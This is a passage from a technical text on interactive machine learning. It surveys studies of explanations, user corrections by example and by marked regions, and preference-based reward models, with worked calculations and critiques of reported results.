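Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked what happens when people can see a model's reasons but can't correct it. In two experiments of 180 people each, participants reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. The first experiment used a weak model, trained on 16 emails and right 76.5% of the time, and the second used a strong one, trained on 200 emails and right 94.4% of the time. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words the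 model should use.

With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. These effects were additive, so people were most frustrated and least trusting when they saw an explanation but couldn't give feedback. Most of the frustration was with the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words made obvious. An explanation should arguably lower trust in a model that gets a quarter of its emails wrong. With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback changed frustration, but people who had to name important words without seeing the model's own trusted it less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback.

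Many participants expected the model to improve whatever they did. Of the 60 people who gave the weak model no feedback, 53% predicted that it would now correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong. Only 13% of them explained that the model would not improve because it had nothing to learn from. One participant thought such programs "get better as they function". Explanations had no significant effect on this expectation, so an interface has to state separately whether the model is learning.

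The model did not change during either experiment, but Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback afterwards to measure its effect on accuracy. For the weak model, naming words raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 percentage points and correcting labels by 7.1. For the strong model, the gains were 1.4 and 0.7. Seeing explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points. Participants could already tell hockey from baseball, so they needed little help. They did pick up the model's vocabulary. When they had seen the weak model's top three words highlighted, 28% of the words they gave it were among those three, compared with 21% when they had not.

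### Showing the data as well as the model

Explanations can describe what a model learned or summarise its training data, which may show why it learned it. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) compared these two approaches in a study of 70 nurses, paramedics and other health workers. The model predicted diabetes from eight measurements, using the records of 768 patients. The records had visible faults, including many zeros for measurements that cannot be zero. One group saw a dashboard about the data, with distributions, extreme values and a quality score. A second saw one about the model, with its main decision rules and most important risk factors. A third saw both. Participants had 15 minutes to try to raise the model's accuracy by removing variables, restricting their range or choosing automatic repairs.

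Of the 18 people who saw both dashboards, 16 succeeded, and their final accuracy was significantly higher than either other group's. They also found the task more demanding, but their trust in the system and understanding of it were no different.

The study does not show which dashboard works better on its own. *EXMOS* gives success rates of 59.25% for the data group and 40% for the model group, but those percentages fit the stated group sizes only if the groups are swapped, and the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly. The models may also have improved less than their test accuracy suggests, because participants watched that accuracy, tried as many settings as they liked and kept the best, which favours settings that happen to suit that test set.

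Interviews with 30 other health workers help explain why the model dashboard was not enough. Sixteen said that explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. They already had views about which risk factors matter, and they could see what to change from a column full of impossible zeros but not from a list of the model's rankings. After looking at the extreme values, one participant concluded that the fault might be in the system and not in the patients.

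Data summaries suit tables like this one, where each measurement has its own column. A summary of the bird photographs could show that most gulls were at sea, but only if someone had recorded whether each photograph included water.

### Can a display reveal a fault nobody suspects?

Model explanations have the same limitation as data summaries. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, argue that explanations are good for confirming that a model relies on a spurious feature the user already suspects, but poor at alerting the user to one they don't suspect. To test this, they added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to training images as a spurious feature. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to predict "pre-puberty"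 from the tag.

They checked whether each model relied on its planted feature by adding the feature to images the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the planted class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then compared attribution maps on a scale of visual similarity where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. When the tag was in the picture, the correct map for a tag-reliant model was one that highlighted only the tag. Maps from these models matched it fairly well, scoring 0.47 to 0.88 depending on the method and dataset. For blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.35. On dog photographs, maps from normal models also matched the tag-only map, at 0.73 to 0.81, about as well as maps from models that did rely on the tag (0.71 to 0.88). A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore end up correcting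 a fault the model did not have.

When the tag was absent, three of the four mapping methods produced only weakly similar maps for reliant and normal models, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and a user with only one model has no normal model to compare it with.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For models that relied on a planted feature, the median ratings were:

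| Display | Not told of possible spurious features | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who had the warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty models. Concept scores measure how much a named property affects the output, so they can reveal the tag only if someone has thought to name it. To find the tag with an attribution map or a list of influential training images, a user has to start from an image that contains it.

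Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations do contain the information, even if people can't see it. For each planted feature, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell from a model's explanations which kind it was. On simple drawn shapes with a small square as the planted feature, the classifier was right 80% of the time using attribution maps and 89% using influential training images, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 84% using attribution maps of images that belonged to the affected class but had no square.

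This is good evidence that maps contain signs people miss. It is weaker evidence that anyone could find an unknown fault this way, because Cardozo and colleagues trained each detector on models that had the fault it was meant to find. Whoever built the detector therefore knew about the feature, even though the imagined user did not.

People can be good at finding a model's mistakes when they know there may be some, and the layout of the display affects how well they do. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 people check a language model's step-by-step solutions to school maths problems, which contained planted errors. Participants caught 73.5% of errors when the steps were in plain text and 85.6% when they appeared as an interactive diagram. They were also faster with the diagram (57.9 seconds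 per problem against 64.7). Each error was visible in the steps, whereas a model's reliance on blur or a missing tag may not be visible at all.

### A procedure for this step

1. Before anyone looks at an explanation, list features that should not matter, such as backgrounds, labels and camera types. People who know how the data were collected are the best source.
2. Show a mixture of cases: some the model is unsure of, some at random, some the user picks, and some with and without each feature on the list.
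3. Ask for the user's own answer before revealing the model's. Ghai and colleagues suggest this as a way to reduce anchoring, though they did not test it.
4. Show the model's reasons beside a summary of its training data, starting with an overview and giving details on request.
5. Test each suspicion by changing the input. If the birdwatcher edits water into the photographs of the four birds on land, the uncorrected classifier calls all four gulls.
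6. Let users respond to whatever they have seen, and tell them whether and when the model will change.

Showing users what the model does fails if they agree with its wrong answers more often after seeing its explanations. It also fails if they comment only on the features on the screen, if the labels they give in response to the system's queries are little better than guesses, or if they expect the model to improve when it has saved none of their corrections.

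## Correcting by example

Pinning an image in SMILY is a temporary correction, while labelling an item and adding it to the training set is a lasting one. The procedure for lasting corrections is short:

1. Choose a few items.
2. Label each one, or say which of two is better.
3. Retrain the model on all the labels so far.
4. Look at what the model now does with items that nobody has labelled.
5. Choose the next items from what it got wrong, or take back labels that made it worse, and retrain.

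In active learning, the system makes the choice in step 1. Sporring uses the term "machine teaching" when a person makes that choice with the model's current state in mind. Many tools combine the two.

Examples are most useful for preferences that people can recognise but can't put into words. A birdwatcher can sort photographs into restful and busy ones without knowing what makes them so. But the model has to infer the reason for each label, and it may infer the wrong one.

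### Crayons: a classifier in minutes

Crayons, a painting tool from 2003, helped give the field its name. Fails and Olsen's *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* describes how it helps someone design a program that follows a hand on camera. The program needs a classifier that decides whether each pixel is skin or background. The designer paints a few strokes on the hand with a "skin" crayon and a few elsewhere with a "background" crayon. Crayons trains a classifier and colours in the rest of the picture, and the designer paints over the mistakes.

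Every painted pixel is a labelled example, so a few strokes produce thousands. Each pixel has about 175 features, such as its own colour and the colours of larger and larger squares around it. Fails and Olsen wanted training to take at most three seconds, which ruled out the neural networks of the time. They used a decision tree, which sorts pixels by a series of tests like "is the red value above 140?". To save time, Crayons considered only cut-off values from the middle fifth of each feature's range. These trees learned less from the same labels, but designers could make up for that by correcting more often.

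Five people tried four problems, working on each until the classifier matched hand-made labels on 98% of pixels. On average they needed 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, 2 minutes 30 seconds for paper cards on a table, 1 minute 2 seconds for a robot car and 39 seconds for a laser spot. People who painted a little and then looked at the result finished sooner than people who painted a lot before training.

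The 98% target was a weak test for small objects. Crayons worked with images of 320 × 240 pixels, and 2% of that is 1,536 pixels. A laser spot probably covers far fewer, so a classifier that labeled every pixel "background" would have passed. The hand-made labels also covered the training images, so the times measure how quickly people could fit those images, not how well the classifier would follow a hand in another room. Fails and Olsen acknowledged that they prioritized fitting the given images quickly. If the classifier failed on a new image, the designer could add it and paint a correction, which works as long as someone is watching for failures.

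### Why similar examples are not enough

Suppose the birdwatcher wants a classifier for birds in flight and labels two photographs "yes", both of a flying bird against a blue sky. The classifier has two features, *flying* and *blue sky*, and all its weights start at zero. It uses the same learning rule as the gull classifier, so each label changes the constant and the weights of the features present.

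The first label raises both weights and the constant to 0.50, and the second raises them to 0.68. The weights are equal because both photographs have both features. A hundred more photographs of birds against blue skies would leave them equal. A "no" label on a photograph with only one of the two features would separate them.

| Photograph | p(flying) after two "yes" labels | Then "no" to a perched bird, grey background | Or instead "no" to a perched bird, blue sky |
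|---|---|---|---|
| Flying, blue sky | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Flying, grey cloud | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Perched, blue sky | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Perched, grey background | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Rejecting the perched bird on grey, the obvious choice, changes only the constant because that image has neither feature. The classifier still can't distinguish a flying bird under cloud from a perched one in sunshine. The perched bird against a blue sky has the unwanted feature without the wanted one. Rejecting it lowers the *blue sky* weight to −0.11 and leaves the *flying* weight at 0.68. The classifier then gets all four answers right.

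A birdwatcher will look for that photograph only after realising that the sky could explain the labels. People who choose their own examples tend not to think about features they don't care about.

### CueFlik: learning which similarity matters

SMILY's measure of similarity was fixed. An older image search learned its measure from the user, as Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008), in *CueFlik*, describe. In an example from Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2009), a search for "stereo" returns all sorts of pictures, and a user who wants only product photos has no keyword that reliably picks them out. With CueFlik the user drags some images into a "yes" group and some into a "no" group. The system then learns how much each kind of similarity should count:

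distance between two images = sum over kinds of similarity of (weight × distance of that kind)

The kinds include colour, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture. Training looks for weights that bring images with the same label close together while keeping images in general far apart. CueFlik then ranks every image by

score = 1 − (distance to nearest "yes") / (distance to nearest "yes" + distance to nearest "no")

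CueFlik might have one "yes" image, one "no" image and a new image to rank. In colour, the new image is 0.2 from the "yes" and 0.6 from the "no". In shape, it is 0.8 from the "yes" and 0.2 from the "no". If colour and shape each have a weight of 0.5, the weighted distances from the "yes" and the "no" are 0.5 and 0.4, and the score is 0.44. If CueFlik learns from the examples to weight colour at 0.9 and shape at 0.1, the distances become 0.26 and 0.56, and the score rises to 0.68. The user can save the result as a rule, so a "scenic" rule made from pictures of mountains can later re-rank a search for water.

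Fogarty and colleagues asked 12 people to make rules for kinds of images, such as portraits and clip art. For each task, the researchers hid ten target images and measured how far the rule raised them in a ranking of about 1,000. Participants made better rules, with fewer examples and in less time, when the screen showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches than when it showed the whole ranking. Adding images picked by active learning had no significant effect on rule quality. Reusing a saved rule in a new search reduced the number of examples from 24.2 to 17.4, with no significant difference in quality.

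Surprisingly, people did worse when they could see the full ranking. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that it led them to correct borderline images in the middle. These images are hard to rank, and labelling more of them may teach the system irrelevant features.

Later experiments support the idea that people can correct too much. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) report in *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* that participants often kept adding examples after the model had stopped improving, and that their final models were worse than their best ones. Showing participants a varied sample of what the model accepted and rejected, instead of the most certain matches, led to better models and less of this decline. An undo function, which participants used in 68% of their tasks, also reduced the decline and led to better final models in the same amount of time. When participants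 saw a graph of the model's estimated accuracy, they worked longer and tried to make the line go up, but their models were no better.

CueFlik's users sometimes had a concept that its features couldn't express. Some participants made a rule for "sports action shots", which worked surprisingly well although CueFlik had no feature for sport. In a search for "football", action shots may be close-ups, with little grass and a large patch of one player's shirt. When participants refined a good visual rule with images that had the right meaning but looked different, the ranking changed in ways they could not predict. They expected the new examples to add to the rule, but CueFlik could only change which visual similarities counted.

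### MOCHA: counterexamples from a language model

The most informative counterexample may not be in the collection, or the user may not think to look for it. MOCHA, a text-labelling tool, uses a language model to write counterexamples. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of MOCHA in which users sorted restaurant and shop reviews into *price*, *service*, *environment* and *products*.

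After every ten labels, MOCHA searches for short pattern rules that fit them. One rule might label a sentence *products* if it contains "delicious", "good" or a synonym of either. People can read these rules, and software can use them to find sentences that the rules get wrong. Starting from "Breakfast was delicious", OpenAI's GPT-4o looks for phrases that match the *products* rule but belong under another label, such as "good but overpriced". It then rewrites the sentence around one of these phrases, changing as little as possible. MOCHA keeps the new sentence only if it still matches the rule and the language model gives it the other label.

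The new sentences appear below the original. Unchanged words are grey, new words are black, and the words that match the faulty rule are in colour. The user accepts or rejects the suggested label, and the sentence joins the training set for the next round.

Eighteen people used MOCHA. Nine labelled reviews, and nine labelled sentences from tales by emotion. Each spent 25 minutes with each of three versions, in varying order. The first version generated counterexamples without the pattern rules, the second used the rules, and the third also highlighted the changes. Participants labelled an average of 84.6 items with the highlighted version, 69.7 with the rules alone and 70.8 without the rules. They also got through each batch of counterexamples significantly faster with highlighting. They found the highlighted version more useful and felt they learned more about the data from it, but their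 ratings of mental workload did not differ significantly between versions.

To see what the models had learned, Gebreegziabher and colleagues trained each participant's model with and without the labelled counterexamples and compared its labels with the participant's final ones. Precision is the share of the model's labels that were right, recall is the share of the right labels that it found, and F1 combines the two. The averages over all 18 participants were:

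| Measure | Original sentences only | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

F1 rose for 16 of the 18 participants. The only large drop, from 0.92 to 0.78, was for the participant whose model had been best without counterexamples. Precision rose more than recall, as one would expect if the counterexamples mostly narrowed rules that were too broad.

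This comparison probably makes the counterexamples look better than they are. The models that had them also had more training data, and adding as many ordinary sentences might also have helped. The scores are not split by version, so readers can't tell whether rule-based counterexamples helped the model more than the others. It is also unclear whether Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept the scored sentences out of training.

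The models changed in response to the labels. One participant noticed that the rule for *fearful* relied on the word "sister", labelled counterexamples that mentioned sisters but weren't fearful, and eventually got rules based on words like "frighten". Users also changed how they applied the labels. After labelling counterexamples, one participant went back to a sentence marked *service* and added *products*, reasoning that a doctor's surgery sells service as its product. Another widened *service* to include remarks about staff. Others instead used their original label as an anchor when they judged the new sentences.

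Participants' final labels served as the right answers, so a higher score could mean that the model's labels had moved closer to the user's, that the user's had moved closer to the model's, or both. Scoring the model against each user's first labels as well would help to separate the two effects. Users may have good reason to change their minds, since a counterexample can reveal a case they had never considered. A later section covers users whose criteria change.

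### Comparing two outputs

A label needs a category, and for many outputs there isn't an obvious one. People may not know what score to give a summary or a robot's walk, but they can often say which of two they prefer. Developers of language models and other AI agents collect such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives each output a number. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, as Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, set it out:

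probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

loss = −log(the probability the model gave to the output the person preferred)

This formula is the same as the gull classifier's, except that it uses the difference between two rewards instead of a single score. The probability is 0.5 if the rewards are equal and 0.73 if the difference is 1.

Suppose a reward model for chatbot answers has two features, *gives a source* and *long*, with both weights at zero. A person prefers a long answer with a source to a short one without. The model's probability for this preference was 0.5, which is 0.5 below the right answer of 1. The gradient step therefore adds 0.5 to the weight of each feature that only the preferred answer has, so both weights become 0.5. The preferred answer now has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, so the model fits the comparison better.

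The person may have cared only about the source, but the reward model now also favours length. This is the blue-sky problem again, and a comparison that separates source from length solves it. Given a choice between a short answer with a source and a long one without, the person picks the short one. Both had a reward of 0.5, so the gap is again 0.5. The *source* weight rises to 1 and the *long* weight falls to 0.

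In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the chatbot gives a source 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for an answer with a source and 0 for one without. One gradient step of size 1 raises the log-odds of giving a source by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21, which raises the probability from 30% to about 35%. Repeating this over many questions makes the change apply more generally. Developers can also leave the chatbot's weights unchanged, have it write several answers and show the user the one with the highest reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) mentions both uses.

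A comparison shows only which of two outputs is better, so the model can't learn from it that both are bad. For the same reason, rewards for answers to different questions may not be comparable. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the answers to one question score 101 and 100, and the answers to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs fit the same preference equally well, but the rejected answer to the first question scores far above the preferred answer to the second.

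Comparisons are one of several alternatives to labels. *Beyond Labels* (2026) asked people to rank items or pick the best example of a category, and found that a model could learn from fewer of these questions than ordinary label requests.

### Whose preferences the reward model learns

The birdwatcher trains a classifier for their own use, but the people who compare a chatbot's answers for a developer are usually not the people who will use it. Most reward models also pool all the comparisons. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a short answer and 30% a long one. The best-fitting reward is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher for the short answer. If the system always shows the answer with the highest reward, everyone gets the short one, including users who agree with the 30%. Training has moved the model closer to what the raters expected as a group, but it may have moved it further from what an individual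 user wanted.

Reward models can instead learn each person's preferences from a small number of that person's own comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested this on preferences from real people, about summaries and about chatbot answers. For people the models had not met in their main training, these were the shares of held-out comparisons they predicted correctly:

| Reward model | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
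|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| Personal, from comparisons only (a method called MRM) | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| Personal, also using unlabelled answers (PerSPL) | 70.1% | 81.0% |

On summaries, both personal methods beat the pooled model by more than five points. On chatbot answers, MRM did slightly worse than the pooled model, and PerSPL's lead of about three points was roughly as large as the variation between training runs. Personal reward models clearly help in some tasks, but twelve comparisons from a new chatbot user give little information about what that user wants.

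Predicting how people rate personalized answers seems even harder. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' rankings correlated only weakly with human ratings, at about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Even trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

### What a 60% gain measured

Pairwise comparison is slow, and the user has no say in which pairs appear. Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward can take more than 700 comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that lets the user choose what to compare. A circular chart places similar clips of the robot's behaviour near each other. Lines show which clips the user has compared and suggest pairs about which the reward model is uncertain. The user selects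 two groups, watches the clips, removes any that don't belong and says which group is better.

Comparing a group of four clips with a group of six could produce 24 pairs. The system uses only six, enough for every clip to appear at least once, because training on all the pairs often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Seeing the whole range also helps people avoid comparisons that are true but uninformative. Early in training, the robot mostly falls over. If the user says only that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. The user also has to make less obvious comparisons, such as ranking crawling forward above lying still.

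*Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a press release from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), announced a 60% improvement to a popular method for fine-tuning AI models. The figure comes from a study of ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for 21 minutes with ordinary pairs of clips and 21 minutes with the new display. The researchers told them to aim for movement to the right and, if two clips were about equal on that, to prefer the one where the robot was higher. The researchers then scored the trained robots with a formula for the task that was not given to the reward model.

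| Measure | Pairs | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Preferences that contradicted the formula | 12.8% | 10.8% |

The 60.9% gain is the difference between the two average scores. It isn't evidence about language models, and it doesn't measure whether the robot did what its user personally wanted, because everyone had the same assigned goal. The new display produced the better robot in seven of ten cases, but Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. Participants also gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the new display, so much of the gain may come from the amount of feedback. Participants found the display more useful than ordinary pairs but harder to use.

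The paper's other main figure, 69.34%, comes from simulated users on six tasks. That difference was statistically significant, but the simulated user of the new display chose its groups using the true scores, which a real person can't do. When both methods were limited to the same number of preferences, the new display's advantage shrank and was no longer significant.

The researchers' own demonstrations are closer to the situation in which examples are most useful, because they wanted Hopper to do a double backflip and no scoring formula for one existed. They compared groups for 34 minutes, which produced 1,032 preferences, and Hopper learned to do one. However, the display works best with fewer than 200 clips per round, and Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that it would scale to the range of text a language model can write.

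## Correcting by region

A label gives the model the right answer but not the reason for it. The classifier for flying birds therefore came to rely on blue sky, and the birdwatcher needed an example of a perched bird against the same sky to correct it. Marking a region supplies part of the reason directly. By painting over the sky, the birdwatcher indicates that nothing there should affect the answer.

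Cropping a query in SMILY does this for a single search. For the correction to last, the mark has to change how the model is trained. The mark can be used to add a penalty to the loss or to create new training images in which the marked part looks different.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a classifier for tissue slides has two features. *Gland* is +1 if the glands look cancerous and −1 if they don't. *Stain* is +1 if the slide is dark and −1 if it is pale. The hospital that supplied the training slides happened to stain all its cancers dark and everything else pale, so the two features always agree. The classifier computes

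score = gland weight × gland + stain weight × stain

and training tries to bring the score to +1 for cancer and −1 for benign tissue, with the squared gap as the loss.

On these slides, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, such as 1 and 0, 0.25 and 0.75, or 0 and 1. More slides from the same hospital would not help, because each training step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them at its starting value. If training ends with 0.25 for gland and 0.75 for stain, a cancer from a second hospital, which stains its cancers pale, scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the classifier reports it as benign.

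Now a pathologist marks the stain as irrelevant, and the system adds a penalty on its weight:

loss = (1 − gland weight − stain weight)² + (stain weight)²

Starting from the faulty weights and moving a quarter of the gradient at each step gives:

| Step | Gland weight | Stain weight | Score, dark cancer | Score, pale cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
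| 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty lowers the stain weight, which worsens the fit to the labels. The label term then raises both weights and the penalty lowers the stain weight again, so weight gradually shifts from the stain to the gland. From the second step on, the classifier labels the pale cancer correctly, although it was never trained on one.

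Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove a general version of this. Their bound on a model's error on new data has roughly this form:

error ≤ error of the best model that obeys the constraint + a term for how flexible the permitted models are + a term for chance

A constraint leaves fewer models to choose from, so the second term shrinks and training needs fewer labels. But the first term can grow if the user is wrong that the marked region doesn't matter. For example, if dark staining did reflect something about the tumour, a rule against using it would exclude the best classifier.

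### A penalty on the gradient

An image network has no single weight for "stain". Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient instead, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Their loss is

loss = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where n runs over the examples, k over the classes, d over the pixels (or words) and i over the network's weights.

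The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₙₖ is the probability the model gave to each class. The second term is the correction. Aₙ_d is 1 if someone marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 if not. The term squares the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to each marked pixel, so an image without marks adds nothing to it. The third term keeps the weights small, which makes the model's output change more smoothly.

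The procedure is:

1. Train the model and show the user which parts of some images it responds to.
2. Let the user mark the parts that should not count.
3. Set λ₁ so that the first two terms are about the same size.
4. Retrain with the full loss.
5. Test the model on images in which the marked part no longer goes with the label.

Step 3 departs from the usual practice of choosing such settings by accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out images contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it will score higher. Ross and colleagues found that setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ₁ outweighed the labels, and the model's predictions became no better than guesses.

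The method shrinks the gradient in irrelevant regions because nobody knows how large it should be in relevant ones. Even in a relevant region, the gradient should be small when the model is already certain of its answer.

The main test, Decoy MNIST, uses handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network that got 96% of ordinary test digits right got only 55% right on Decoy MNIST. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored its ordinary accuracy.

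Ross and colleagues also tested how many marked images the method needs. They made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. Making it switch to the top-row rule took about 1,000 images with the corners marked, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough.

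Marks can also reduce the number of labels needed. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant pushed the network towards the harder rule and made it less accurate until it had enough data.

If nobody knows what to mark, the computer can produce alternative models. It trains a model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as if they were irrelevant, trains another model that has to avoid them, and repeats. An expert then chooses among models that give similar answers for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, although some later models relied on the squares again.

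### Counterexamples instead of a penalty

The gradient penalty requires a model with gradients and access to its training loss. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, avoided both requirements by turning the mark into extra data. They also named the wider approach explanatory interactive learning: the model shows its reasons along with its answer, and the person can correct either. Their method, CAIPI, works like this:

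1. The system picks an unlabelled item, predicts its label and highlights the parts that contributed most.
2. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the highlighted parts are irrelevant, the person marks those parts.
3. For each marked part, the system makes one or more copies of the item in which only that part differs. The copies keep the label.
4. The system adds the item and its copies to the training set and retrains.

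The system uses LIME to find the parts to highlight. LIME changes parts of an input at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

In the tissue example, the copy is a cancer slide with pale stain, still labelled "cancer". Fitting it requires the gland weight minus the stain weight to be 1, and fitting the original slides requires the two weights to sum to 1. The only solution is a gland weight of 1 and a stain weight of 0, the same as with the penalty.

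Teso and Kersting list three ways the system can alter the marked part: use random values, a chosen alternative, or the value from another item of the same class. The last would do nothing here, because every other cancer slide in the training set is also dark.

They tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothes with the same kind of grey squares. Without corrections, the network got 48% of test images right. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above the 85% reached with the gradient penalty. No person marked the squares; a program randomised them using their known positions. Seventeen students took part in the research, but they answered a questionnaire about what a model had learned and did not correct it.

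Some models also respond poorly to the extra data. On Ross's coloured images, counterexamples hardly changed one linear classifier, which tended to spread its weight over many pixel comparisons. Another, which favoured a few large weights, moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

### Six methods on the same shortcuts

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of using marked regions. Four penalise the model for relying on the marked region. One measures that reliance with input gradients, one with Grad-CAM (a coarser map from the network's later layers), one with second derivatives, and one with a layer-by-layer calculation called CDEP. The fifth, HINT, rewards the model for attending to a region marked as relevant. The sixth uses CAIPI's counterexamples.

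The digits and clothes had planted grey squares. The third dataset, photographs of skin lesions, had a natural shortcut, because coloured patches lie beside some of the lesions. These are the shares of test images that each model got right:

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut in training | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Shortcut, no correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
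| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Second-derivative penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

On the planted squares, the gradient penalty and the counterexamples undid nearly all the damage. On the skin lesions, no method improved accuracy.

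Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the shortcut region was still highlighted on attribution maps. For the clothes classifier, the gradient penalty cut this share from 25% to 0% on gradient maps, but only from 35% to 24% on Grad-CAM maps and from 58% to 27% on LIME maps. A correction looks most successful on the kind of map it targets during training. But the corrected classifier was as accurate as one trained on images without the squares, so the remaining highlights may be errors in the maps rather than the model.

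The skin lesion experiment had the opposite mismatch. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the highlighted share of the patches from 35% to 1%, as measured on Grad-CAM's own maps, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Telling a model to ignore one wrong region doesn't tell it which region is right, and after another correction the maps highlighted dark corners in the photographs, a shortcut the researchers had not known about.

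Real users will make mistakes, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the tests with worse marks. An incomplete mark covered only the top half of the square, and an arbitrary one covered a strip that contained neither the square nor the object. These are the changes in accuracy on clothes, in percentage points:

| Method | Correct marks | Incomplete marks | Arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
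| Grad-CAM penalty | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Second-derivative penalty | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT (reward) | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

CDEP gained from arbitrary marks, which should change nothing. On the digits it gained almost as much from them as from correct marks (17.8 points against 18.2), so most of its benefit does not come from what the user marked. Counterexamples work much less well when marks are incomplete, because half of the square remains in every copy and the model can still use it to predict the answer.

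The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen marked images out of 60,000 to overcome the squares, while counterexamples took considerably more. Most methods could repair a network that had already trained on the shortcut for 50 passes through the data. Friedrich and colleagues simulated all of this feedback, so the number of masks doesn't show how long a person would take to draw them.

### When the map changes and the model does not

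The gradient penalty constrains the model's slope only at the training images. This is enough for a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere, but a neural network can be flat at every training image and steep between them.

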